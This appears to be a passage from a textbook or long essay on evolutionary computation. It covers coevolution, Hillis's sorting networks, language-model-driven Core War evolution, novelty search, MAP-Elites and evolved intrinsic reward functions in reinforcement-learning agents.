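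"No objective" is accurate if it means that there is no written fitness function, but it doesn't fit Avida, whose table of rewards comes close to being one. The designers also had goals. Ray wanted growing diversity, and Lenski and colleagues wanted to see whether EQU would evolve. Organisms in all these systems have realised fitness, which can depend on qualities that nobody asked for, such as the robustness to mutation behind survival of the flattest. None of this means that the organisms themselves have an objective. Tierra's ancestor runs its copying routine without comparing possible actions, and it has nothing like the inherited reward functions that some evolved agents use to learn.

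So far, evolution under intrinsic selection has mostly failed to keep producing new things, which was the hope behind it. In Ray's Tierra, shrinking programs stopped getting shorter in every run, at 22 instructions in one and at 27 or 30 in others, and longer runs did not shrink them further. When the rules favoured neither short nor long programs, program length stayed at around 80 instructions for up to 1.4 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800, and Ray never saw it leave that range. Taylor finds Tierra's innovations limited to better-optimised code and new ways of exploiting other programs, and judges that most systems of this kind produce only more of the same.

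Results from more recent soups are mixed. In soups that ran the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues often saw several generations of replicators displace one another, with the later ones using faster copying instructions. In soups that used the related 8080 and a different arrangement of memory, the replicators always seemed to be the same two bytes repeated, and nothing more elaborate emerged.

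Taylor built a related system called Cosmos and concluded from his experiments that such models need a clearer theory of what they should contain (*From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, 1999). He complained that they fix the structure of the organisms in advance, restrict how organisms can interact, and leave out competition for matter and energy. In his view, creative evolution needs organisms that can come to sense and use parts of their world they had ignored, as some animals came to use sound or flight. A Tierran program has almost nothing like this to discover, because its world consists of memory, processor time and other programs. On Taylor's account, a designer who wants more novelty has to think harder about the environment and will probably end up writing more of the rules.

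## Fitness that depends on the rest of the population

Tierra's parasites reproduced quickly only while hosts were nearby. A designer can build the same kind of dependence into a written fitness function by scoring candidates in contests with one another. Researchers call this coevolution when the opponents are evolving too. Contests are useful when nobody can specify in advance what a good candidate does, as long as the winner is clear. The drawback is that a candidate's score can change when its opponents do, even if the candidate stays the same.

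### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose every candidate in a large population always plays the same move, and plays it against everyone else. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If r, p and s are the shares of the population that play rock, paper and scissors, their average scores are

$$f_R = 0.5r + s,\qquad f_P = 0.5p + r,\qquad f_S = 0.5s + p$$

| Population | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors |
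|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rock, 30% paper, 10% scissors | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 10% rock, 60% paper, 30% scissors | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Paper's fitness depends on what the rest of the population plays. It has the highest score in the first population because most of its opponents play rock. Under fitness-proportional selection, paper grows from 30% to 45% of the population in one generation. Scissors shrinks from 10% to 7%, but its score rises from 0.35 to about 0.49 because there is now more paper to beat.

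The population's average score is 0.5 in both rows, and it would be 0.5 for any other mixture, because every win is another member's loss. In chess scored this way, a population of beginners and a population of grandmasters would each average 0.5 when playing among themselves, so a graph of average fitness would stay flat even if the players improved enormously.

### Subjective and objective fitness

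*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) distinguishes a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external metric. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (Richter, 2014) calls these subjective and objective fitness. Subjective fitness is a player's score against particular opponents, while objective fitness doesn't depend on the other players.

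Watson and Pollack used "number games" to study the difference. In the version that Richter gives, there are two populations of numbers, and a number's objective fitness is simply its size. Selection uses only the subjective fitness, which is the share of a random sample from the other population that the number exceeds:

$$f_{\text{sub}}(x) = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}\text{score}(x, s_i)$$

Here μ is the size of the sample, and the score is 1 if x is larger than the opponent sᵢ and 0 otherwise. An individual with value 50 that meets opponents with values 10, 20, 30 and 60 has a subjective fitness of 0.75. Many generations later, an individual with value 70 that meets 65, 80, 90 and 95 has a subjective fitness of 0.25, although it is objectively better. If the values in both populations fell together, their members could keep getting respectable scores.

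Richter shows that the two kinds of fitness are similar when the sample is large and the opponents are spread evenly over the range. During a run, the sample is usually small and the opponents are bunched together. Richter also says that objective fitness can in principle be obtained by combining all possible interactions. That works for numbers, but in rock, paper, scissors every move scores 0.5 if the three opponents count equally, and if they don't, the best move depends on their weights. For many games, then, someone has to decide how much each opponent counts before a strategy has an objective fitness.

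### Three ways for coevolution to stall

Populations can cycle through the same strategies. Watson and Pollack trace this to "intransitive superiority", where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. A population may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, with each strategy beating the one before.

One population can also get too far ahead of the other. If the numbers in one population lie between 80 and 90 and those in the other between 20 and 40, every number in the first scores 1 and every number in the second scores 0. Selection then picks parents at random in both. This loss of gradient, or disengagement, has the same effect as the bootstrap problem in robotics, but it can happen after a run has been going well. One remedy is to give the highest score to opponents that win most but not all of their contests, so that scores on the losing side still differ and selection can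 act on them.

A third problem arises when candidates need several skills. Suppose every game in a population of game players is decided in the opening. Endgame skill then doesn't affect anyone's score, and mutation erodes it. An opponent that survives the opening will beat players whose ancestors would have beaten it. Watson and Pollack found that strategies involving several skills, and a gap between how candidates score against each other and how they perform by an external measure, can each cause oscillation or failure on their own.

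These failures are hard to tell from progress during a run, because scores are relative to current opponents. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a check in which, after the run, the best individual from each generation competes against the best from every earlier generation. A scissors champion that has just replaced paper will beat its immediate predecessors but lose to the earlier rock players, which reveals the cycle. The check needs many contests (4,950 for 100 generations), and a champion that wins all of its contests may still lose to opponents that never evolved in the run.

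### Hillis's sorting networks

The classic success of coevolution is in designing sorting networks, a problem where objective fitness is available. A sorting network is a fixed list of exchanges. Each exchange compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three exchanges are enough to sort three numbers, first on positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. For 16 numbers, the best human-designed network shrank from 65 exchanges in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

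Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved populations of 65,536 sorting networks, each with 60 to 120 exchanges. He gave them a head start by filling in the first 32 exchanges used by most of the best known networks. He scored each network by the percentage of test inputs it sorted correctly, estimated from a random sample, and bred the higher-scoring half of the population.

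The best network from these runs had 65 exchanges. Hillis saw that the search was wasteful for two reasons. The population settled on a few decent solutions and could not improve without first getting worse, and after a few generations almost every network passed most of the tests, so the tests hardly distinguished one network from another.

He therefore made the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs that shared a grid location with a sorting network. The network scored by sorting the inputs correctly, and the parasite scored one point for each input the network got wrong. If many networks had the same flaw, the parasites that exposed it multiplied, and networks with that flaw scored lower. With parasites, the best network had 61 exchanges, one more than the best human design.

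The score did not include length in either version. Each individual carried two copies of its instructions, and where the copies differed, the network performed both exchanges. Long networks therefore came from individuals with mismatched copies, whose offspring often lacked a crucial exchange. Short networks bred more reliably, so damage in breeding helped to shrink the networks, whereas in genetic programming it may make programs grow.

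Unlike most coevolving systems, sorting networks have a conclusive test, so researchers could check whether the networks had improved. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence, so 65,536 tests show whether a 16-input network works.

Hillis reports little data for his well-known comparison of runs with and without parasites. He says the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives results only for the best network from each kind of run. He also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but gives no results for either. Some of the improvement might therefore come from changing the tests rather than from evolving them. Taylor groups the experiment with those in which populations compete at a set task.

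### Language models in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, and a warrior dies once each of its processes has executed an illegal instruction. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves widely, and some search for an enemy before attacking.

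Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, evolved warriors with a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, making the changes. The model saw a warrior's code and an instruction to improve it, but not the results of its battles. A battle between N warriors over T time steps hands out N units of fitness, with the survivors at each step sharing N/T equally:

$$\text{Fitness}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_i(t)}{\sum_j A_j(t)}$$

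A is 1 while a warrior is alive and 0 after it dies. If two warriors both survive, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. The formula rewards both staying alive and killing rivals, without a separate term for either.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a specialist against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the specialists could beat or draw with 96.3% of these warriors, but most had learned little beyond how to fight their own target, and the average specialist could beat or draw with only 27.9%.

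In the full method, each round evolves a new warrior against all the earlier champions, which stay frozen. Kumar and colleagues ran this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 unseen warriors written by people. The share of these human-written warriors that a champion could beat or draw with rose over the rounds, and one evolved warrior beat about 80% of them. Keeping more old champions as opponents also reduced cycling. The number of rock-paper-scissors triplets among champions fell by 77% when new warriors evolved against ten earlier champions instead of one.

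The human-written panel serves as the external metric. Once the opponents are fixed, a warrior's results against them are a property of the warrior, like a score on a set of fitness cases. A simple linear model could partly predict these results from a numerical summary of the warrior's code, explaining about 46% of the variation in how many of the panel a warrior could beat or draw with. But the panel is a sample of one community's ideas, and a warrior that does well on it might do badly against something that community never thought of.

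Kumar and colleagues also report that separate runs became more alike in behaviour, though not in code, and compare this with the independent evolution of eyes. They measured a warrior's behaviour by its scores against the panel. Some of the convergence may follow from the general improvement, because two warriors that beat nearly everyone have nearly the same scores even if they win in different ways. The convergence was weak and appeared only when they pooled many runs.

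Their method also changes the fitness function more gradually than the coevolution in Hillis's experiment. Old champions never adapt, and each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents, so the fitness function changes less each round.

### Novelty search

A score can depend on other candidates without any contest. One example is novelty search, the alternative to partial credit that rewards robots for ending up somewhere new. The designer chooses a way to describe behaviour as a list of numbers and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance from the k nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones:

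$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest. Candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold join the archive, which discourages the search from going back over old ground.

Suppose robots move along a line, behaviour is the point where a robot stops, and k is 2. Earlier robots have stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 10. A robot that stops at 2.5 scores 0.5. One that stops at 14 is 4 and 11 away from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores the mean, 7.5. Once other robots have stopped at 13 and 15, a robot that stops at 14 scores only 1. The behaviour loses its advantage because the population has changed, as paper does when the population switches to scissors.

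In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze. The objective-based score was higher the closer the robot finished to the goal, while the novelty score used only the robot's final position. The two algorithms were otherwise the same. Lehman and Stanley also ran a control that picked parents at random.

| Maze | Objective-based score | Novelty | Random selection |
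|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the objective-based search about 56,000. In the hard maze, as in the earlier example of a robot seeking a light, closeness to the goal was misleading. Robots in dead ends near the goal got high scores, and their descendants stayed there. Under novelty search, robots that finished in a dead end no longer scored well once enough others had finished there.

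Lehman and Stanley also evolved a two-legged walker in simulation. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for walkers evolved with a distance score. Early on, nearly every walker falls over, and a distance score favours whichever falls furthest. A novelty score also keeps walkers that fall in a new way, including some that are beginning to move rhythmically. The novelty score compared walkers by their position at each second, so it included information about timing that the distance score did not. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding timing to the distance score would have favoured a particular style of walking.

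### Does novelty search abandon objectives?

Despite the title *Abandoning Objectives*, a critic could argue that the designer has only moved the objective into the description of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley's own experiments are the best evidence on this question.

Their results with novelty search depended heavily on how they described behaviour and on the maze's outer walls. They repeated the hard maze with behaviour described by distance from the goal, so that two robots on opposite sides of the goal could count as doing the same thing. Novelty search then solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. They also removed two outer walls, which let robots wander into empty space and keep producing novel behaviour there indefinitely. In that maze, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the objective-based score in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

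But the description did not need fine tuning. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a trial worked about as well as recording it once. So did dividing the maze into squares and treating all robots in a square as identical, unless the squares were very large. With only 16 squares, the search still succeeded but took about three times as many evaluations.

The novelty score also omits an important fact, the location of the goal. If the designer moved the goal to another corner of the same maze, the objective-based score would have to change but the novelty score would not. The robot did have sensors that pointed towards the goal, but selection didn't use that information. The designer chose final position because they knew that getting somewhere was what mattered. Lehman and Stanley make this point when they advise making sure that the metric captures the differences one hopes to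 see.

Novelty search arguably has a fitness function, but one that doesn't measure progress towards what the designer wants. The robots don't seek novelty. A robot that heads for a corner no other robot has reached may do the same on every trial, and its behaviour is novel only compared with that of the others.

Despite their title, Lehman and Stanley deny that novelty search is simply better. They expect it to struggle where nothing limits the possible behaviours, and note that it does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. In a replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret, novelty alone reached the goal fastest, while novelty combined with the ordinary score found more exact solutions.

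### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines an ordinary score with a record of different behaviours. The designer divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells, and each cell holds at most one candidate. The program picks a random candidate from the grid, mutates a copy of it, runs the copy, and works out its score and its cell. If the cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score, the program puts the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy.

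For the artificial ant, the cells might be ranges for the number of turns an ant makes. Suppose the cell for fewer than 100 turns holds an ant that ate 60 pellets. A new ant that eats 55 and also makes fewer than 100 turns is discarded. One that eats only 20 but makes over 300 turns survives if its cell is empty, although it would lose almost any tournament. It then has the same chance of being picked as a parent as the ant that ate 60. An ant's pellet count doesn't depend on the other ants, but how many descendants it leaves depends on which others have landed in its cell. The number of turns only determines the ant's cell, and unlike with an objective in Pareto ranking, a higher number is neither better nor worse.

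The Core War experiments used MAP-Elites within each round, sorting warriors into a grid of cells by how many processes they started and how much of the memory they used. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so that only the best warrior survived, the search did noticeably worse, especially in later rounds. In the filled grid, warriors with many processes did best, presumably because an enemy has to stop all of them. Among warriors with few processes, the better ones used more of the memory.

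### Letting a language model judge what is interesting

Distance in a behaviour grid or a novelty formula is a crude measure of what people find new. Lehman and Stanley point out that a maze search could continue for ever after reaching the goal, producing robots that stop at slightly different points. Each would be novel by the formula, but a person watching would be bored. Lehman and Stanley left the difference between complex and interesting behaviour for later research.

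Some recent systems give this judgement to a language model. In OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues introduced in 2024, language models propose new tasks for a simulated agent and write the code for the environments. A language model then compares each proposal with similar tasks in an archive, and the system drops those that the model doesn't classify as interestingly new. The agent trains on the remaining tasks, each with its own reward for success, and gets no reward for being interesting.

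Such a verdict is relative, like a novelty score. A task about crossing a gap on moving platforms may pass the first time and fail once the archive holds ten others like it. The designer no longer has to choose a distance formula, which helps with tasks that nobody knows how to describe with a few numbers. But what counts as different now depends on the model's training, the wording of the prompt and which earlier tasks the model sees, and this is harder to inspect than a formula. Anyone can work out why the robot that stopped at 14 scored 7.5, while a model's verdict may change with a rephrased question or a new version of the model. A designer can compare the model's verdicts with people's on a sample of tasks, but the search is meant to move on to tasks unlike any in the sample.

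## Reward functions that evolve inside the agent

Some systems put a reward function inside the agent and let evolution change it. Each agent inherits a rule that turns its experiences into a numerical reward, and during its life it learns behaviour that increases its total reward. Selection still depends on fitness, so a reward rule spreads only if the agents that learn from it leave more offspring. In novelty search, by contrast, selection favours robots that finish somewhere new, but the robots have no internal reward for doing so.

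Evolution can therefore adapt agents to regularities that last for many lifetimes, while learning adapts them to whatever holds within one. A learning version of the red-berry forager, for example, might inherit a reward for reaching red cells but have to learn how to get to them. The light-switching robots also learned during their lives, but nothing in their genotype marked one experience as better than another.

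### Reinforcement learning and the source of reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. After each action the agent receives a reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it can expect. Many agents do this by learning to predict reward. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. When it takes that action, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′, it revises the estimate:

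$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random.

Reinforcement learning works with any reward function, so the theory leaves open where rewards come from. In most applications, an engineer writes them. Singh, Lewis and Barto looked for an evolutionary answer in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), and a longer paper followed in 2010. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows the agent receiving reward from its environment. This is misleading for animals, whose reward signals arise inside them, for example in the dopamine system. The two papers therefore divide the environment into an external part, the world outside the animal, and an internal part,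 which includes whatever computes the reward. Here "agent" means only the part that learns and makes decisions. The agents in earlier sections correspond to the whole animal, including its internal environment.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues also distinguish primary rewards, which are innate, from secondary rewards, which are learned predictions of primary ones. They conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself. Some psychologists once tried to explain curiosity as a secondary reward, arguing that animals explore because exploring has led to food before. But children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that connection. Animals also keep exploring when it no longer leads to food, whereas a secondary reward weakens unless the primary one keeps following it.

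### An inherited evaluation network

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had already combined evolution and reinforcement learning in a simulated ecosystem. Each organism inherits an evaluation network, which rates how good its situation is. Those ratings train an action network, which determines what the organism does. Each organism's life is simulated moment by moment, and birth and death rates result from the organisms' own decisions rather than being set by the experimenters, so fitness is implicit, as in Tierra.

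Singh and colleagues describe the evolved network as a secondary reward function. An organism with such a network is born with judgements about situations that a Q-learning agent would have to learn from experience. They propose instead that evolution should supply only the primary rewards and leave these judgements to learning.

### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues treat the choice of reward as an optimisation problem. Take a learning agent A, a set R of reward functions it could use, and a distribution P of environments it might be born into. If the agent learns from reward function r in environment M, its life produces a history h, and the fitness function F gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

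$$r^* = \arg\max_{r\in R}\;\operatorname{E}_{M\sim P}\;\operatorname{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),\,M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Suppose two environments are equally likely. Agents with reward function A have fitness 10 in the first and 2 in the second, an average of 6. Agents with reward function B have fitness 9 and 7, an average of 8. B is optimal, although it is slightly worse in the first environment.

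One candidate in R is the fitness-based reward, whose total over a life equals the agent's fitness. If fitness is the number of offspring, this reward is 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. The optimal reward is the best candidate in R, so by definition it does at least as well as the fitness-based reward. The experiments are therefore useful mainly for showing how large the difference is and what the better rewards look like.

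Singh and colleagues tested large sets of reward functions by running agents with each function in many environments and comparing the average fitness it produced. No population evolved in these experiments, but the framework doesn't depend on any particular search method.

### Food, water and boxes

In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations change only between lives. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step and adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after drinking it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step.

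Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the important difference is in the first row, where thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised agents for being thirsty while hungry, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

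The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half open for one step, during which the agent could eat, and then the food escaped. An open box had a 0.1 probability of closing at each step. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so an agent's actions in the first half of its life could raise its fitness only in the second half.

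The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. After a meal, it gave 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. The best fitness-based reward gave 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 otherwise. Under the first reward, a hungry agent loses least by opening boxes, so it learns where they are and how to open them while they are still empty. When food appears, the agent collects it at a nearly constant rate from the start, whereas agents with the fitness-based reward still have to learn that boxes lead to food.

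The reward also changed how the agents foraged. Those with the best reward ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Alternating gives more food because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk between boxes takes fewer. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to give alternating this advantage.

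Two rewards that favour the same behaviour in the long run can lead to different fitness. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but in both experiments agents that received zero for hungry steps did much worse than agents with the best reward. The best fitness-based reward for the boxes was slightly negative for every hungry step. Singh and colleagues attribute its advantage to exploration. An agent's estimates start close to zero, so if α is 0.5, the estimate for an action that brings −0.01 drops to about −0.005. This is below the estimates for untried actions, so the agent tries those next. A reward of zero doesn't have this effect.

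### An agent rewarded for variety

The 2010 paper adds a world of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only when they share a cell. It learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model uses the current observation as the full state of the world, so it can't represent that the agent has just looked in a corridor and found it empty.

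The reward for taking an action had two parts:

$$r = \beta_F\,\varphi_F + \beta_c\Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big)$$

The term φ_F is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is therefore larger for actions the agent hasn't taken recently.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
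| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent with the fitness-based reward gets stuck after about one worm because its model keeps predicting food where it has already eaten. It does far worse than an agent that moves at random. The best reward function gives 0.147 for eating a worm, 0.49 for an action the agent last took two steps ago, and 0.98 for one it last took a hundred steps ago. An agent with this function gets most of its reward from variety, which leads it to eat nearly seven times as many worms as the random agent. It still needs the small reward for eating, or it would eat worms only as part of its exploring.

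Singh and colleagues say that such rewards "emerge", which slightly overstates what the search did. They included the recency term because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the search only set its weight. But the search could have set that weight to zero, so the large value it found is still informative.

They also argue that rewards for things like food and rewards for things like play differ only in degree. Eating is more directly tied to fitness than opening an empty box, but both predict evolutionary success, so both are proxies in the sense used earlier.

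### Why fitness can be a poor reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these results to the agents' limits. If an agent could foresee every consequence of its actions, no reward would work better than fitness. Real agents plan a limited distance ahead, live for a limited time, and learn imperfect models, and a different reward can compensate for these limits.

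Their clearest test uses the three corridors again, but now the agent can see the worm and they vary how many steps ahead it plans. Reaching a worm takes a plan of up to eight steps. An agent that plans three steps ahead and gets reward only for eating has no reason to prefer one move to another when the worm is further away. A reward for variety at least makes it search the corridors systematically. The benefit disappeared at both extremes:

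- With a depth of zero, the agent doesn't plan and acts at random whatever its reward.
- With a depth of eight or more, the fitness-based reward already produces optimal behaviour.
- At the depths in between, the better reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

Sorg and colleagues also tested agents that could plan any number of steps ahead but had inaccurate models of their world. One was the agent that can't see the worm. Another couldn't tell apart two cells in a dark room at the centre of its grid. When rewarded only for food, it kept entering the dark room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The third faced a fan that blew it away from the worm, but its model assumed that the worm's position didn't affect its movement. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps. The last column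 is for agents that avoid the problem, by remembering where they have looked in the first world and by taking the long way round in the others.

| World | Random moves | Reward for food only | Best reward | Agent that avoids the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the second and third worlds, the best reward included a heavy penalty for being where the agent's model made errors, so the agent stayed away from the dark room and the fan. The best reward for the dark room also worked well with the fan, at 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, so it seems to reflect the agent's weakness as well as the layout of one grid.

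Sorg and colleagues designed these four worlds to expose particular limits, so the results don't show how common such gains are. A fifth experiment used a standard task, in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. A reward that included the height of the tip outperformed the ordinary reward at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

All this goes against the well-known advice in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Barto also co-wrote both papers on optimal rewards. Singh and colleagues still consider it good advice for people who write rewards by hand, because agents often learn to collect rewards for subgoals without ever reaching the main goal. Their own rewards avoided this problem because they had tested each one against fitness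 over whole lifetimes.

Engineers can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is optimal by adding hints called shaping rewards, whose influence fades as the agent learns. These would not have helped the agent that can't see the worm, because it has to keep exploring for its whole life. It needs a reward that changes which behaviour is optimal.

### Genetic programming and group selection

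Trying every reward function on a list is practical only when the list is short. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead used genetic programming to search for reward functions in the world with food and water. Each program in the population was a reward function, scored by the amount of food eaten by agents that learned from it.

The evolved reward functions beat the best of the 3,240 from the earlier search when they had the same inputs, hunger and thirst. Niekum attributes this to evolution being able to use any value, not just those on a fixed list. Adding the agent's position as an input made the result slightly better. Adding two or four random-number inputs slowed progress relatively little. These were early results on one small problem, which Niekum had chosen because it was easy to analyse.

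The score can also be assigned to a group. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied games in which five agents collect apples and each has a reason to act selfishly. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick them as fast as possible destroy the supply.

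In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each player's reward was the sum of a fixed part from the game and an evolved part. A small neural network calculated the evolved part from the rewards that the five players had recently received. They evolved these reward networks separately from the policy networks that chose the players' actions. In each game, the five players had different policy networks but shared one reward network. They selected policy networks by the individual player's return and reward networks by the total return of all five players.

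Without reward networks, the total reward was 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest. Giving each agent its own reward network, selected on that agent's own return, didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest, because these networks tended to evolve to favour selfish behaviour. Shared reward networks did as well as a reward that other researchers had hand-designed to make agents dislike inequality. Individual reward networks also did very well if cooperative agents played only with each other, but sorting agents this way requires a reliable sign of which ones are cooperative.

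Wang and colleagues then looked at the weights of the best shared networks. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in the final layer was close to zero, and they think the network simply made other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also needed a reason to object when others took too much. This interpretation is tentative and rests on only a few numbers. The experiment was also easier for the agents than most real situations, since each one knew exactly how much reward the others were getting.

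The selfish result makes sense because a reward for helping others lowers an agent's own return, so selection on individual return removes it. Under group scoring, the same reward spreads. The two cases used the same learning algorithm and games, but differed in whether selection between reward networks was based on individual or group success.

### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates round agents that move about a walled two-dimensional world and eat by touching food. Eating raises an agent's energy, while moving and staying alive lower it. At each step, an agent's chance of having a child rises with its energy, and its chance of dying rises with age and falls with energy. No score decides which agents reproduce. A child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a mutated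 copy of its parent's reward weights, but it starts with a random policy network and so inherits nothing its parent learned.

The reward has two inherited weights:

$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|$$

Here n is the number of food items eaten in that step and |a| is the force of the agent's movement. Both weights started close to zero. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each.

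The weight for food became positive in all five runs and usually exceeded 4. The weight for movement became slightly negative in three runs, which would help agents save energy, and strongly positive in the other two. When it is positive, the reward for moving can far exceed the reward for food, even though moving uses up the energy that eating provides. Agents ate about one item every 1,000 steps. If the weight for food is 4, the weight for movement is 1 and an agent moves with a force of 50, it receives 500 units of reward for moving over those 1,000 steps and 4 for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement gets newborn agents to explore before they have found any food, though it may hinder them once they know how to forage.

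The rewards that evolved depended on how hard it was to find food. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents ate about 4.5 times as much per step and their reward weights barely evolved. The weights also barely evolved when all the food was in the middle. When the food moved from corner to corner, the weight for movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

In further experiments, Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food with its own reward weight. When this food gave a fifth as much energy as normal food, its evolved weight ranged from negative to positive. A negative weight might help by leaving agents free to look for better food. When the second food was instead poisonous and reduced the agents' energy, its weight was positive in most runs. The agents survived anyway because their reward for normal food was larger and normal food was about three times as common.

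Some of these weights may not have given the agents any advantage. When Kanagawa and Doya let weights mutate without selection, the weights drifted over many steps towards large values of either sign. Drift could therefore easily explain a positive weight for poison in most of a handful of runs. The weight for normal food is better evidence of selection. It was positive in all five runs, which would happen only about once in 32 times if its sign were random, and it was consistently positive in a larger world too.

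As in Tierra, the rules of the simulation influenced what evolved, even though nobody scored the agents. Kanagawa and Doya set the chances of birth and death to keep the population at around 130 to 150. They also chose the two quantities that the reward could depend on, so an agent could not have evolved a reward for staying near other agents, however useful that might have been.

### Reading an objective from the genotype

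With most evolved controllers, an experimenter has to infer what the agent is optimising from its behaviour, and it may not be optimising anything. With an agent that inherits a reward function, the experimenter can read that function directly. The agent in the corridors, for example, gets most of its reward from variety, while its fitness is the number of worms it eats. The experimenter can also give the same learner the fitness-based reward and compare the results, as Singh and colleagues did.

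How directly the reward function guides an agent's choices depends on how the agent learns. The agent in the corridors uses its reward function to compare possible plans, so the function is an internal objective in the strict sense. The Q-learning agents compare learned predictions of reward. Kanagawa and Doya's agents have a policy network that turns observations into movements. Their inherited reward weights determined how learning changed that network, but the trained network may not compare actions at all. An experimenter would still have to check how closely the agents' behaviour matches those reward weights.

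These cases show that selection for one quantity can favour agents that pursue another, even when the search could have chosen a reward equal to fitness. Limited agents can achieve higher fitness this way, so the mismatch need not be a failure of the search. But in all these systems, the researchers built a learning agent with a place for a reward function, and the search only had to fill it in. The cases leave open the separate and harder question of whether evolution would produce anything similar in a controller without such a place.

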